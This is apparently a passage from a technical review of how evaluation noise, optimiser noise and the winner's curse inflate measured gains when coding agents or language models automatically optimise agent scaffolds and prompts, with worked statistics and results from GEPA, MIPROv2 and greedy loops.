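Pairing reduces the number of rollouts needed. If an edit helped every task equally and the tasks resembled WebArena's, a paired comparison would need about 470 rollouts per version to detect a 5-point gain, instead of 1,570. Bjarnason and colleagues get a similar reduction by rerunning a fixed set of tasks. They calculate that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine full runs of each agent, or 4,500 rollouts, where the unpaired formula gives 9,800. A 1-point gain takes 36 runs. But these figures apply to the agent's performance on those 500 bugs. If the goal is a better agent for other bugs, the optimiser also has to account for the variation that comes from the choice of tasks.

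### Evaluation noise and optimiser noise

So far the scaffold has stayed fixed while its score moved, which is evaluation noise. Optimiser noise arises one level up, when the same optimiser, run again from the same starting point, finds a different scaffold. If $H$ is the scaffold that a search returns and $\hat{J}(H)$ its score on fresh rollouts, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{J}(H)) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(J(H))}_{\text{optimiser noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat{J}(H) \mid H)\big]}_{\text{evaluation noise}}.$$

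Rerunning the final scaffold a hundred times reduces only evaluation noise. Measuring optimiser noise requires repeating the search.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, directly measures evaluation noise. It scored the same unedited starting agent afresh in each optimisation run, four or five times per benchmark. The standard deviation of these scores was 14.5 on TerminalBench, 10.4 on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp and 7.8 on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld. Variation this large can mislead a whole search, because if the starting agent's one measured score is too low, almost any first edit will seem to help.

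The clearest measurement of optimiser noise comes from outside scaffold design. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each, and scored each finished program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so there was almost no evaluation noise. Yet the scores of programs from identical runs had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they drew three runs from each of two combinations that used the same model, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of draws. They estimated that telling two agents on the same model apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of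 each. If comparing two ways of optimising a Balatro scaffold also took 39 searches each, at $160 per search with its final evaluation, the comparison would cost about $12,500, excluding the proposer.

Optimising an agent usually involves both kinds of noise. In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) let coding agents improve a smaller agent on five benchmarks, with up to three repeats per condition. They attribute most of the differences between optimisers to variation between runs. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 improved the average score by only 0.03. Each final agent was tested once, so the scores alone can't separate the two kinds of noise, but the agents' designs show that the optimisation runs differed. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, some runs gave the optimiser the same instructions to use helper agents. About half of these runs replaced the language model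 with fixed rules, and the rest kept it.

### When the agent learns as it goes

Ye and colleagues studied agents in which each of the two kinds of noise increases the other. After each task, a language model writes a lesson into a memory bank, which the agent reads in later tasks. This is a form of scaffold optimisation without an acceptance rule. They tested Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures from successful attempts, and ReasoningBank, which draws lessons from both successes and failures. They ran both systems with GPT-5-mini, three times in each setting.

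Without memory, the agent's best and worst runs on WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks differed by 4.4 points. Chance explains most of that difference. The share of tasks that the agent solved in some runs but not others implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points between runs, close to the 2.0 that Ye and colleagues observed. The gap between best and worst runs was 7.8 points with ReasoningBank and 2.8 with Agent Workflow Memory. Across three benchmarks, runs varied more with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons.

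That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a standard deviation based on three runs is itself very noisy and each memory-free result is used in two of the 24 comparisons. If memory had no effect and the comparisons were independent, 17 or more increases would occur about 3% of the time. In three further runs, ReasoningBank varied more than the memory-free agent in five of six WebArena categories, which supports the finding. The finding held up less well with other models, where memory increased the variation in 7 of 12 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

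The memories do show how noise could build up. When WebArena's map site failed to load a route, the agent estimated the driving time from the haversine (straight-line) distance. It correctly answered that a university was within an hour of the airport and received full marks. The memory bank then recorded the estimate as a reliable fallback. The agent used this lesson more often when it entered the bank earlier. Grading errors also affected the memories. In one task the agent correctly reported spending "$0.00", but the grader required "0" and marked the answer wrong. The resulting lesson was to look for purchases made under other accounts.

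Task order had a larger effect than memory itself. WebArena's default order runs roughly from easy to hard, with the memory-free agent passing about 75% of tasks at the start and fewer than 40% after task 150. In that order, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the memory-free agent, but the difference was not statistically significant with three runs (p = 0.23) or six (p = 0.07). In two shuffled orders, it scored an average of 4.5 points below the memory-free agent, but it kept its small gain on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark that relies on images. Ye and colleagues suspect that vague tasks and missing information about the environment lead to bad lessons. Supplying the grading criteria, error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the lost performance.

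### When false acceptances are most likely

Under greedy acceptance, the chance of keeping a harmful edit depends on the size of the harm relative to the standard error of the difference between versions. With three Balatro games per version and a standard deviation of five rounds, that standard error is about four rounds, so an edit that lowers the agent's average by one round would still beat the incumbent about 40% of the time. With 50 games per version, at about $107 each, that falls to 16%. An edit with no effect wins about half the time however many games are run, but more games make its false gain smaller. Choosing the best of many candidates makes these errors worse.

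A long horizon raises the risk of misjudging an edit, because rollouts have more chances to diverge and each one takes more compute, so the optimiser can run fewer of them on the same budget. If the reward comes only at the end, the optimiser also has no scores from earlier stages to check whether an edit helped where it was supposed to.

Small true effects may be the hardest condition to avoid, because they become more common as agents improve. Ye and colleagues note that ReasoningBank originally raised a web agent's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9%. The same method added 1.5 points to their own agent, which started at 54.8%. By the unpaired formula, detecting the original gain takes about 760 rollouts per version, and detecting the smaller gain takes about 17,400.

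## Why keeping the best score produces false gains

An optimiser that tries 20 useless edits will almost certainly find one that scores higher than the starting scaffold, even if each score is as likely to be too high as too low. The optimiser keeps the highest score, which usually belongs to a candidate that was lucky. This selection biases the winner's score upward, an effect called the winner's curse.

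### The highest of several noisy scores

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. The paper shows that the chosen project is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, even though the chosen option is worth zero.

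The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the analyst then picks the best one more often. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of one, but Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* traced that figure to a faulty simulation, so the effect fades more slowly than first reported. If an agent's measured score has a standard deviation of 8 points and the true scores of three edits are 8 points apart, the winner's measured score would still be about 4 points too high on average.

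The idea predates the term "optimizer's curse". Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 paper on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell in a petroleum journal. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimated the oil the most. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a paper that covered much of the same ground a year after Smith and Winkler's and was cited three times in 20 years. That paper and Smith and Winkler's both used Bayesian methods, which can pull a surprisingly high estimate back towards what was plausible beforehand.

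### A search in which nothing helps

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out what an optimiser would report if no edit made a difference. Their hypothetical loop scores the starting scaffold and $N$ candidates on the development set and uses greedy acceptance. All versions have the same true performance, and their measurement errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$.

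In this loop the incumbent is always the version with the luckiest score so far. The optimiser accepts candidate $i$ only if its error is the largest of the $i+1$ errors drawn up to that point. Each of those $i+1$ versions is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance is $1/(i+1)$. Adding up these chances gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{acceptances}] = \sum_{i=2}^{N+1} \frac{1}{i}.$$

The optimiser accepts the first candidate half of the time, the second a third of the time and the twentieth about 5% of the time. The log of such a search would show quick early progress that levels off, much like the log of a search that was working.

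The final incumbent has the largest of $N+1$ errors, while the starting scaffold's error averages zero. If the errors are normal, the expected reported gain is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reported gain}] = \sigma\, m_{N+1},$$

where $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. On new tasks with a fair grader, the expected gain is zero.

Suppose the development set has 40 tasks, and the agent attempts each one once and succeeds half of the time. The standard deviation of a score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 40}$, or 7.9 points. With 20 useless candidates, the starting scaffold has a 1-in-21 chance of getting the best score, so there is a 20-in-21 chance that at least one candidate beats it. The optimiser accepts 2.6 useless edits on average. Since $m_{21}$ is about 1.89, the apparent gain is about 15 points, so an agent with a 50% success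 rate appears to have a 65% success rate. Scores on 40 tasks move in steps of 2.5 points, so ties lower the 20-in-21 chance from 95% to about 94%.

The table repeats the calculation for searches of other sizes. Sixty candidates is about the size of a typical Meta-Harness search.

| Useless candidates | Chance that one beats the start | Expected acceptances | Apparent gain with 40 tasks | Apparent gain with 400 tasks |
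|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 83% | 1.5 | 10.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 95% | 2.6 | 14.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 60 | 98% | 3.7 | 18.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 99 | 99% | 4.2 | 19.8 points | 6.3 points |

Most of the false gain comes from the first 20 candidates. With 40 tasks, going from 20 candidates to 99 adds only about 5 points. Using ten times as many tasks cuts the false gain by about two-thirds.

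#### Shared tasks

These figures are too high for most real searches. Every candidate runs on the same development tasks, so the luck they share cancels out when they are compared. If the errors in any two candidates' scores have correlation $\rho$, the expected gain becomes $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_{N+1}$. In the WebArena results of Ye and colleagues, about 70% of the variance lay between tasks. With a correlation of 0.7, the apparent gain in the 20-candidate example would shrink from about 15 points to about 8.

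However, the expected number of acceptances stays at 2.6. It depends only on every version having the same chance of being the luckiest, and shared luck doesn't change which version is luckiest. The exception is perfect correlation, where all the scores are identical and the optimiser accepts nothing. This would happen if the agent had no randomness and the edits were inactive.

That exception does not apply to long-horizon agents, because two rollouts on the same seed soon diverge, making much of their luck independent even when the tasks are shared. In Balatro, a single game's result has a standard deviation of about five rounds, so a search over 20 useless candidates with three games each would show a false gain of about 5.5 rounds on average. Chen and colleagues treat their result as a reference point, not a bound, because a real proposer reacts to earlier scores and real edits have effects.

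#### Errors that new tasks do not remove

A selected candidate can also owe its score to a grader's systematic mistakes. If a language-model grader gives higher marks to longer answers, an edit that makes the agent wordier will score well, and it will score well again on new tasks with the same grader. Chen and colleagues write $b(H)$ for the grader's systematic error on scaffold $H$, and $\lambda$ for the share of this error that also affects the grader used in the final test. On average, the final test then overstates the true gain by

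$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[b(H_{\text{final}}) - b(H_{\text{start}})\big].$$

Using the same grader in the same way makes $\lambda$ equal to 1. Switching to a different grader model doesn't necessarily bring $\lambda$ to zero, since different models can share a bias. Checking that the booking exists in the database avoids this particular problem, because wordiness doesn't affect the result.

### Edits with small real effects

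Real proposers write some edits that help and some that do harm. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a loop in which the proposer writes a batch of $K$ candidates from the same incumbent, and the optimiser considers only the one with the highest score. The measured gain of candidate $k$ over the incumbent is

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k, \qquad \Delta_k \sim N(\mu, s^2), \quad c \sim N(0, e_c^2), \quad \eta_k \sim N(0, e_\eta^2).$$

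Here $\Delta_k$ is the candidate's true effect. Its mean $\mu$ is the proposal bias, which is negative if the proposer's edits tend to make the agent worse. Its standard deviation $s$ is the proposal spread, which measures how much the true effects of candidates in a batch differ. The error $c$ is common to the whole batch, because an unlucky score for the incumbent makes every candidate look better. The last term, $\eta_k$, is the random error in the candidate's own score.

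The common error does not affect which candidate comes top. Only true differences and individual luck do, and the share of the variance that comes from true differences is the shrinkage factor,

$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e_\eta^2}.$$

On average, the top-scoring candidate's measured score exceeds its batch's mean by $m_K\sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2}$. A fraction $h^2$ of that average lead is real, and the rest is the winner's curse.

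With four candidates, a proposal spread of 2 points and individual noise of 8 points, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{4 + 64} \approx 8.2$. Since $m_4$ is about 1.03, the winner's measured score is on average about 8.5 points above the batch mean. The shrinkage factor is 4/68, or about 0.06, so only about 0.5 of those 8.5 points is real.

Animal breeders have used the same formula, called the breeder's equation, for decades. When a farmer breeds from just the cows that give the most milk, the calves inherit only part of their mothers' advantage, because some of it came from good pasture or a good year. The equation predicts the calves' gain by multiplying the mothers' advantage by the heritable share, which is $h^2$ in a scaffold search.

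More rollouts raise that share. Halving the noise takes four times as many rollouts per candidate, spread over more tasks:

| Individual noise | Relative cost per candidate | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 1 | 8.5 points | 0.5 points | 8.0 points |
| 4 points | 4 | 4.6 points | 0.9 points | 3.7 points |
| 2 points | 16 | 2.9 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
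| 1 point | 64 | 2.3 points | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |

An optimiser could also use four times the budget to test more candidates. With 16 candidates and the original noise of 8 points, the measured lead rises to about 14.6 points, of which about 0.9 is real. Quadrupling the rollouts per candidate gives almost the same real benefit, but with only 4 points of luck in the measured lead instead of nearly 14. An engineer who looked only at the development score would choose the larger batch because of that extra luck.

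#### When most edits are harmful

The highest-scoring candidate in a batch can still be worse than the incumbent. Suppose the average proposal lowers the agent's score by 5 points, with the same spread and noise as before. The highest-scoring of four candidates would have a measured gain of about $-5 + 8.5 = 3.5$ points, so greedy acceptance would usually keep it, even though its true effect would be about $-5 + 0.5 = -4.5$ points.

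Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and maths tasks, and checked each rewrite on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially when the task was classifying questions. Later rewrites beat the current best instruction only 4% to 39% of the time, depending on the set-up, and on average lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Presumably the first rewrite supplied most of what the short instruction lacked, so further changes were more likely to hurt than help.

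The acceptance rule also makes harmful edits look like improvements, because the only ones it accepts are those that noise helped to pass. If a single candidate edit lowers the agent's true score by 8 points, and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 8 points, the edit passes about 16% of the time. It needs more than 8 points of luck to pass, and edits like this that are accepted have about 12 on average. Their reported gain therefore averages about 4 points, although each one made the agent 8 points worse.

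Losses can add up over a long search. Hu and Tang consider the extreme case in which every edit does the same small amount of harm and each batch runs on new tasks. If each edit lowers true performance by 2 points, every score has noise of 8 points and each batch has four candidates, greedy acceptance keeps an edit from about 74% of batches. True performance then falls by about 1.5 points per batch, or 15 points over ten batches, while every accepted edit is logged as an improvement. The calculation assumes that the proposer never writes a better edit and never runs out of harmful ones, so it more plausibly describes part of a search than a whole one.

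The model also assumes normally distributed effects, whereas Hu and Tang found that an occasional rewrite was catastrophic. Their experiments used prompts and short answers, with one stored answer per instruction and question in each run. Agents whose rollouts vary have more individual noise, which makes $h^2$ smaller and the winner's curse larger if the true effects stay the same.

### How large a measured gain should be

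If an optimiser knew the proposal bias and spread, it could work out the best estimate of each candidate's true effect and keep the winner only if that estimate was positive. Suppose first that there is no common error, so the noise in a measured gain is simply $e$. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the proposal bias and the measured gain:

$$\text{best estimate of } \Delta_k = (1 - h^2)\,\mu + h^2\,\hat\Delta_k.$$

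Setting this to zero and solving for the measured gain gives the Bayes threshold,

$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero. If scores are noisy and proposals differ in their true effects, that threshold is the best one only when $\mu = 0$, meaning that the average proposal is neutral.

When the noise is much larger than the spread, a small average gain or loss per proposal greatly shifts the threshold for keeping the winner. With a spread of 2 points and noise of 8, the ratio $e^2/s^2$ is 16. If the average proposal lowers the score by 1 point, the winner must measure at least 16 points better than the incumbent before it is more likely to help than to harm. The best of four candidates would reach that level in about one batch in 13. If the average proposal adds 1 point, the threshold is −16, and the optimiser should keep the winner even when it measures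 15 points worse than the incumbent. A measurement this noisy carries almost no information, so the optimiser does better to rely on the proposer's record.

The right threshold can also change during a search. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs with a small Qwen model that sorted questions into 50 types, the first batch of rewrites had a bias of 5.6 points and a spread of 8.6, while later batches had a bias of −9.4 and a spread of 7.1. With noise of 8 points, the threshold would be about −5 points for the first batch and about 12 points afterwards. A fixed threshold is therefore too strict at the start of such a search or too lenient later. The usual significance tests have the same problem, because their threshold depends on the noise but not on $\mu$ or $s$.

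When the candidates do share an error, the estimate has an extra term. With $\bar m$ for the average measured gain of the batch, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k \mid \hat\Delta] = \mu + h^2(\hat\Delta_k - \bar m) + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e_\eta^2 + K e_c^2}\,(\bar m - \mu).$$

The middle term adds the real share of the candidate's lead over the batch. The last term adds part of the amount by which the whole batch did better or worse than expected. That part is small when $e_c$ is large, because an unlucky incumbent would then explain a good result as well as four good edits would.

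The rule needs values for $\mu$ and $s$, which Hu and Tang had to estimate in separate pilot runs with hundreds of extra test questions. It also maximises the expected gain from one batch without considering how the choice affects later ones. Over complete searches, their calibrated version of the rule did no better than greedy acceptance. This may be partly because the formulas assume new tasks for every batch, whereas real optimisers reuse the same development set.

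### What reuse of the development set adds

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) points out that two causes of false acceptances would exist even if every batch ran on new tasks. Choosing the best of a batch favours lucky candidates, and making more comparisons makes it more likely that some candidate passes by luck. Standard corrections can handle both by accounting for the number of comparisons. They don't handle the problem added by reusing tasks, because later candidates then depend on how earlier ones scored on the same tasks.

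Suppose, for example, that three of the booking agent's 20 development requests mention Lisbon, and that the agent fails them because it picks flights with long layovers. The proposer reads the traces and adds a rule that prefers direct flights. All three requests now succeed, and the score rises by 15 points. But most customers might prefer a cheaper flight with a stop. The rule would then make the agent worse on other requests, even though it raised the score on these 20.

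Unlike a gain from a lucky rollout, this kind persists in a rerun. The agent would book direct flights to Lisbon every time, so a hundred more rollouts on the same 20 requests would still show the improvement, and only new requests would reveal that it is false.

A standard significance test assumes that the candidate was chosen without reference to the test data. Hiding the traces from the proposer doesn't fully satisfy this assumption, because each decision to keep or reject an edit reveals something about the tasks. If a rule about direct flights is kept and a rule about cheap flights is rejected, the proposer can infer which kind of request the development set contains. Sun and colleagues count the possible sequences of decisions. With two candidates per batch, each batch has three possible outcomes, so a search can reach its tenth batch by $3^9$, or 19,683, different routes. Each route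 may lead the proposer to write different candidates, and scores on the development set determine which route the optimiser follows. Counting only the 20 candidates it tested therefore understates how much choice the search had.

A proposer that reads full traces, as in Meta-Harness, receives far more information about the tasks than a list of decisions would provide. This is a trade-off, because the same traces allow it to find genuine faults.

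Reuse also makes it unclear what a final score measures. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the score of the candidate that happened to win from the performance to expect on new tasks after running the same search again. The two are equal if there was no search, but they differ once the search uses the development tasks to choose the winner.

### The lucky incumbent

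The error in a measured gain is the error in the candidate's score minus the error in the incumbent's. If the optimiser stores the incumbent's winning score and compares every later candidate with it, the luck in that score lowers all of their measured gains.

In the earlier example with 40 tasks and 20 useless candidates, the final incumbent's score is about 15 points too high on average. An edit that truly adds 5 points would then need another 10 points of luck to beat it. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is about 10%, compared with about 3% for a useless edit. If the optimiser instead measured the incumbent afresh before each comparison, the good edit would win about 67% of the time and the useless one 50%. The inflated score therefore makes the optimiser reject most real improvements, but an even larger share of useless edits.

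Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and their experiments give it some support. They compared the edits that greedy loops accepted with their model's predictions for new tasks. The average overstatement was close to the prediction for edits accepted in the first batch. It was clearly smaller than predicted for edits accepted against an incumbent that had itself won on the same questions, as one would expect if luck had inflated the incumbent's score and made it harder to beat.

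It is less clear whether this makes the search miss real improvements. In one set of runs, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the development questions fell from 61% in the first batch to 1.7% in batches 11 to 20. The share that did better on the held-out questions fell only from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the optimiser was rejecting good edits. However, most of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the margin of error of the held-out test. The share of larger improvements fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as steeply as the share that beat the incumbent on the development questions. Hu and Tang also tried drawing new questions for every batch, so that a lucky score on old questions would not carry over. This did not raise the final gain, although they tested it in only one setting with three runs.

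#### Noisy evolution strategies

Researchers in evolutionary computation studied the lucky incumbent, a solution kept because its score was high by chance, long before language models could edit scaffolds. An evolution strategy keeps one solution (the parent), changes it at random, and replaces it if the changed version scores better. In *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, Arnold and Beyer analysed such a strategy on a simple mathematical problem with noisy scores. When the strategy never rescored the parent, the parent's score became systematically too high, and the search went through long periods without progress. If the changes have no effect, as in the null loop of Chen and colleagues, this bias is the largest of a growing number of random errors, and it grows more and more slowly.

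Yet the strategy made more progress per step than one that rescored the parent every time. With rescoring and strong noise, the search accepted so many bad changes that it often moved away from the solution, whereas expected progress without rescoring was never negative. The bias that built up was still larger than ideal, and Arnold and Beyer suggest that rescoring the parent occasionally may be better than always or never.

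*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) proves a stronger result for a standard test problem. The algorithm must turn a random string of $n$ bits into all ones, and the score is the number of ones before the first zero. With some probability, noise flips one bit just before scoring. If the algorithm rescores the parent at every step, it remains efficient only when the noise probability is at most of order $(\log n)/n^2$, which is tiny for long strings. If it keeps the old score, it remains efficient even with noise in a constant share of evaluations. For 100 bits, noise in half of all evaluations then raises the paper's upper bound on expected steps from 10,000 to about 60,000.

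This is because a falsely high score does damage only until the algorithm finds a solution that is really that good, and on this problem a suitable change is always available. If the algorithm rescores the parent at every step, noise can make a good parent look bad at any step, and a much worse version can then replace it.

These results are a good reason not to assume that rescoring the incumbent always helps, but they are weaker evidence that a scaffold search can safely skip it. Antipov and Doerr expect similar behaviour when random changes alter the true score by more than the noise does. In the example with a spread of 2 points and noise of 8, the noise is larger. A scaffold search also tries perhaps 20 or 60 candidates, so after a false gain of 15 points it may never produce an edit good enough to match the incumbent's score.

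## How large the false gains are in prompt optimisation

To measure a false gain, a researcher scores the starting and final prompts on held-out questions and compares the improvement with the gain on the development set. Scoring several hundred extra questions takes little compute in prompt optimisation because most tasks are short. In the experiments that have made this comparison, the share of the apparent gain that was real ranged from none to nearly all.

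### Measuring the overstatement

Call a prompt's development score minus its held-out accuracy its inflation, $I$. The winner of a search usually has positive inflation. The starting prompt can have some too, in either direction, because a small development set may happen to contain unusually hard or easy questions. If $G_{\text{dev}}$ is the gain on the development set and $G_{\text{held}}$ the gain on held-out questions, the overstatement is

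$$G_{\text{dev}} - G_{\text{held}} = I_{\text{final}} - I_{\text{start}}.$$

Hu and Tang, whose selection model predicts how much of a winner's lead is luck, also made the most thorough measurements. In their main study, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrites its own instruction for one of three tasks. In TREC it sorts questions into 50 types, in Banking77 it matches customers' messages to 77 kinds of banking request, and in GSM8K it solves school maths problems. The starting instruction is a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." A run goes like this:

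1. The model reads the current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions.
2. The optimiser scores all four on the development set, which has 16, 64 or 256 questions and stays the same throughout the run.
3. Greedy acceptance keeps the best version if it beats the incumbent.
4. After 20 rounds, the researchers compare the final instruction with the starting one on 600 held-out questions.

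The questions in step 1 come from a separate pool, so the size of the development set affects only the scoring, not the proposer's input. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the first run, and ran each condition eight times. In earlier experiments with three runs per condition, greedy acceptance with 16 questions had made the 1.5B model 5.4 points worse on Banking77. In the eight new runs, the average loss was 0.6 points, well within chance.

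### Results for greedy acceptance

The table gives average results in percentage points for development sets of 16, 64 and 256 questions.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 | Held-out gain, 64 | Held-out gain, 256 | Final inflation, 16 | Final inflation, 64 | Final inflation, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
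| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The final development score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. This reduction in the gap was statistically significant in three of the four rows and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). The development score was also most misleading on Banking77, where with 16 questions it rose by 12.5 points on average while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

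A larger development set also improved the final instructions on TREC, by 10.5 points for the 1.5B model and 6.4 for the 7B model. It made no clear difference on GSM8K, where the final instructions were never much better than the starting one. More accurate scores help only if the proposer writes a better instruction, and most rewrites after the first round were no better than the incumbent. Stronger proposers made little difference. When a 14B model wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model, 9% to 20% of its later rewrites were improvements.

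The improvement on TREC was expensive. Scoring four candidates in each of 20 rounds takes 1,280 answers with 16 questions and 20,480 with 256.

With 16 development questions, the 32 greedy runs accepted 69 edits, of which 19 (28%) lowered held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, they accepted 150 edits, of which 49 (33%) lowered it. The larger development set did not reduce the share of false acceptances, but it did make them less harmful. The share of accepted edits that lowered accuracy by more than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out test, fell from 19% to 11%. Many of the others had effects so close to zero that even 600 questions are too few to show whether they helped.

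Each accepted edit adds its own error to the incumbent's inflated score. With 16 questions, scores overstated the gains from edits accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average, and the gains from edits accepted against an incumbent already selected on the same questions by 5.2 points. A run accepted only about two edits, yet its total gain was overstated by about 14 points.

### GEPA, MIPROv2 and better starting prompts

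An optimiser looks more reliable when it starts from a one-sentence instruction than from a prompt an engineer has already worked on, because the one-sentence instruction leaves more room for real improvement. Hu and Tang checked this with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. Starting from one sentence, the model gained 37 to 39 points on TREC, almost all of it from the first rewrite. They then restarted the loop from the final instruction of one of these runs, and only 5% of further TREC rewrites improved on it. On Banking77, 45% did, but only 5% by more than 2 points.

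They also ran GEPA and MIPROv2 on the same tasks. Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. The table compares the average gains on the development set and the 600 held-out questions. The GEPA runs that started from a one-sentence prompt had a budget of 1,000 calls, where one call scores one prompt on one question.

| Optimiser and starting prompt | Task | Development gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Development gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
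|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop, good prompt | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop, good prompt | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, one sentence | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, good prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, good prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
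| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 questions, GEPA's apparent gain on TREC was 38.8 points and its real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2, with a standard error of 1.7. On GSM8K the model already got about 95% of the questions right, and GEPA returned prompts that were slightly worse than the starting one.

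These figures describe the validation scores that GEPA uses to choose a prompt, which are also the scores an engineer sees when running it. They don't cast doubt on GEPA's published results, because Agrawal and colleagues measured those on separate test sets.

Starting from a good prompt, GEPA with 16 questions showed the same 25-point gain on both tasks, but very little of it was real. The greedy loop did no better, though its comparison is slightly less reliable than the others because Hu and Tang decided to add four more runs after seeing the results of the first four.

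A measured gain can be too large because the starting prompt scored too low by chance, as well as because the winning prompt scored too high. On the 16-question TREC sets, GEPA's gains were overstated by an average of 19.6 points. Inflation in the final prompts' scores accounted for 14.1 of those points, and the other 5.5 arose because the starting prompt scored below its true level on those questions. Such errors can be large with so few questions. In the MIPROv2 runs on TREC, the starting prompt's development score ranged from 30 points below its held-out accuracy to 7 points above it.

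The selection model correctly predicted that the overstatement would shrink with more questions, but it underestimated how large the overstatement would be for GEPA. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value, probably because GEPA also uses the validation scores to decide which prompts to develop further.

### What a small development set buys

In the GEPA rows, the held-out gain on TREC was about 19 points whether GEPA chose its prompts with 16 questions or 256. Using only 16 questions badly inflated the score but did not produce a worse prompt.

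GEPA has a fixed budget of calls and tests every prompt that enters its pool on all the development questions. With 256 questions, 1,000 calls cover fewer than four full evaluations, so the proposer wrote only three to five new prompts per run, compared with 38 to 45 with 16 questions. The extra attempts in the 16-question runs made up for the less reliable selection among them.

Hu and Tang tested whether this would change with a larger budget. After 2,250 calls, GEPA's pool held an average of 91 prompts when it used 16 questions and 9 when it used 256. The held-out gains on TREC were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. On Banking77 they were 3.7 and 0.8, a difference that chance could explain. The overstatement with 16 questions was 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. The two versions did not use the same total compute, however, because the budget counted only calls to the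 small model that answered the questions, and the 16-question version called the larger proposer about ten times as often.

With MIPROv2, a smaller development set saved money but didn't allow more search, because the optimiser wrote 16 instructions at the start and ran 24 trials whatever the size of the set. The larger set raised the real gain on TREC from 5.8 points to 11.4 and did better in all five runs. Scores on 16 questions were often too coarse to separate the candidates. In three of the ten 16-question runs, between six and nine instructions tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first of them, which was the starting prompt.

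Even with more search, GEPA could fail to return the best prompt it had found. In the 16-question runs on TREC with 1,000 calls, Hu and Tang scored twelve prompts from each run on the held-out questions. The best of the twelve beat the one GEPA returned by 4.9 points on average. The winner's curse again explains some of that difference, but probably not all of it, because the standard error is only about 2 points.

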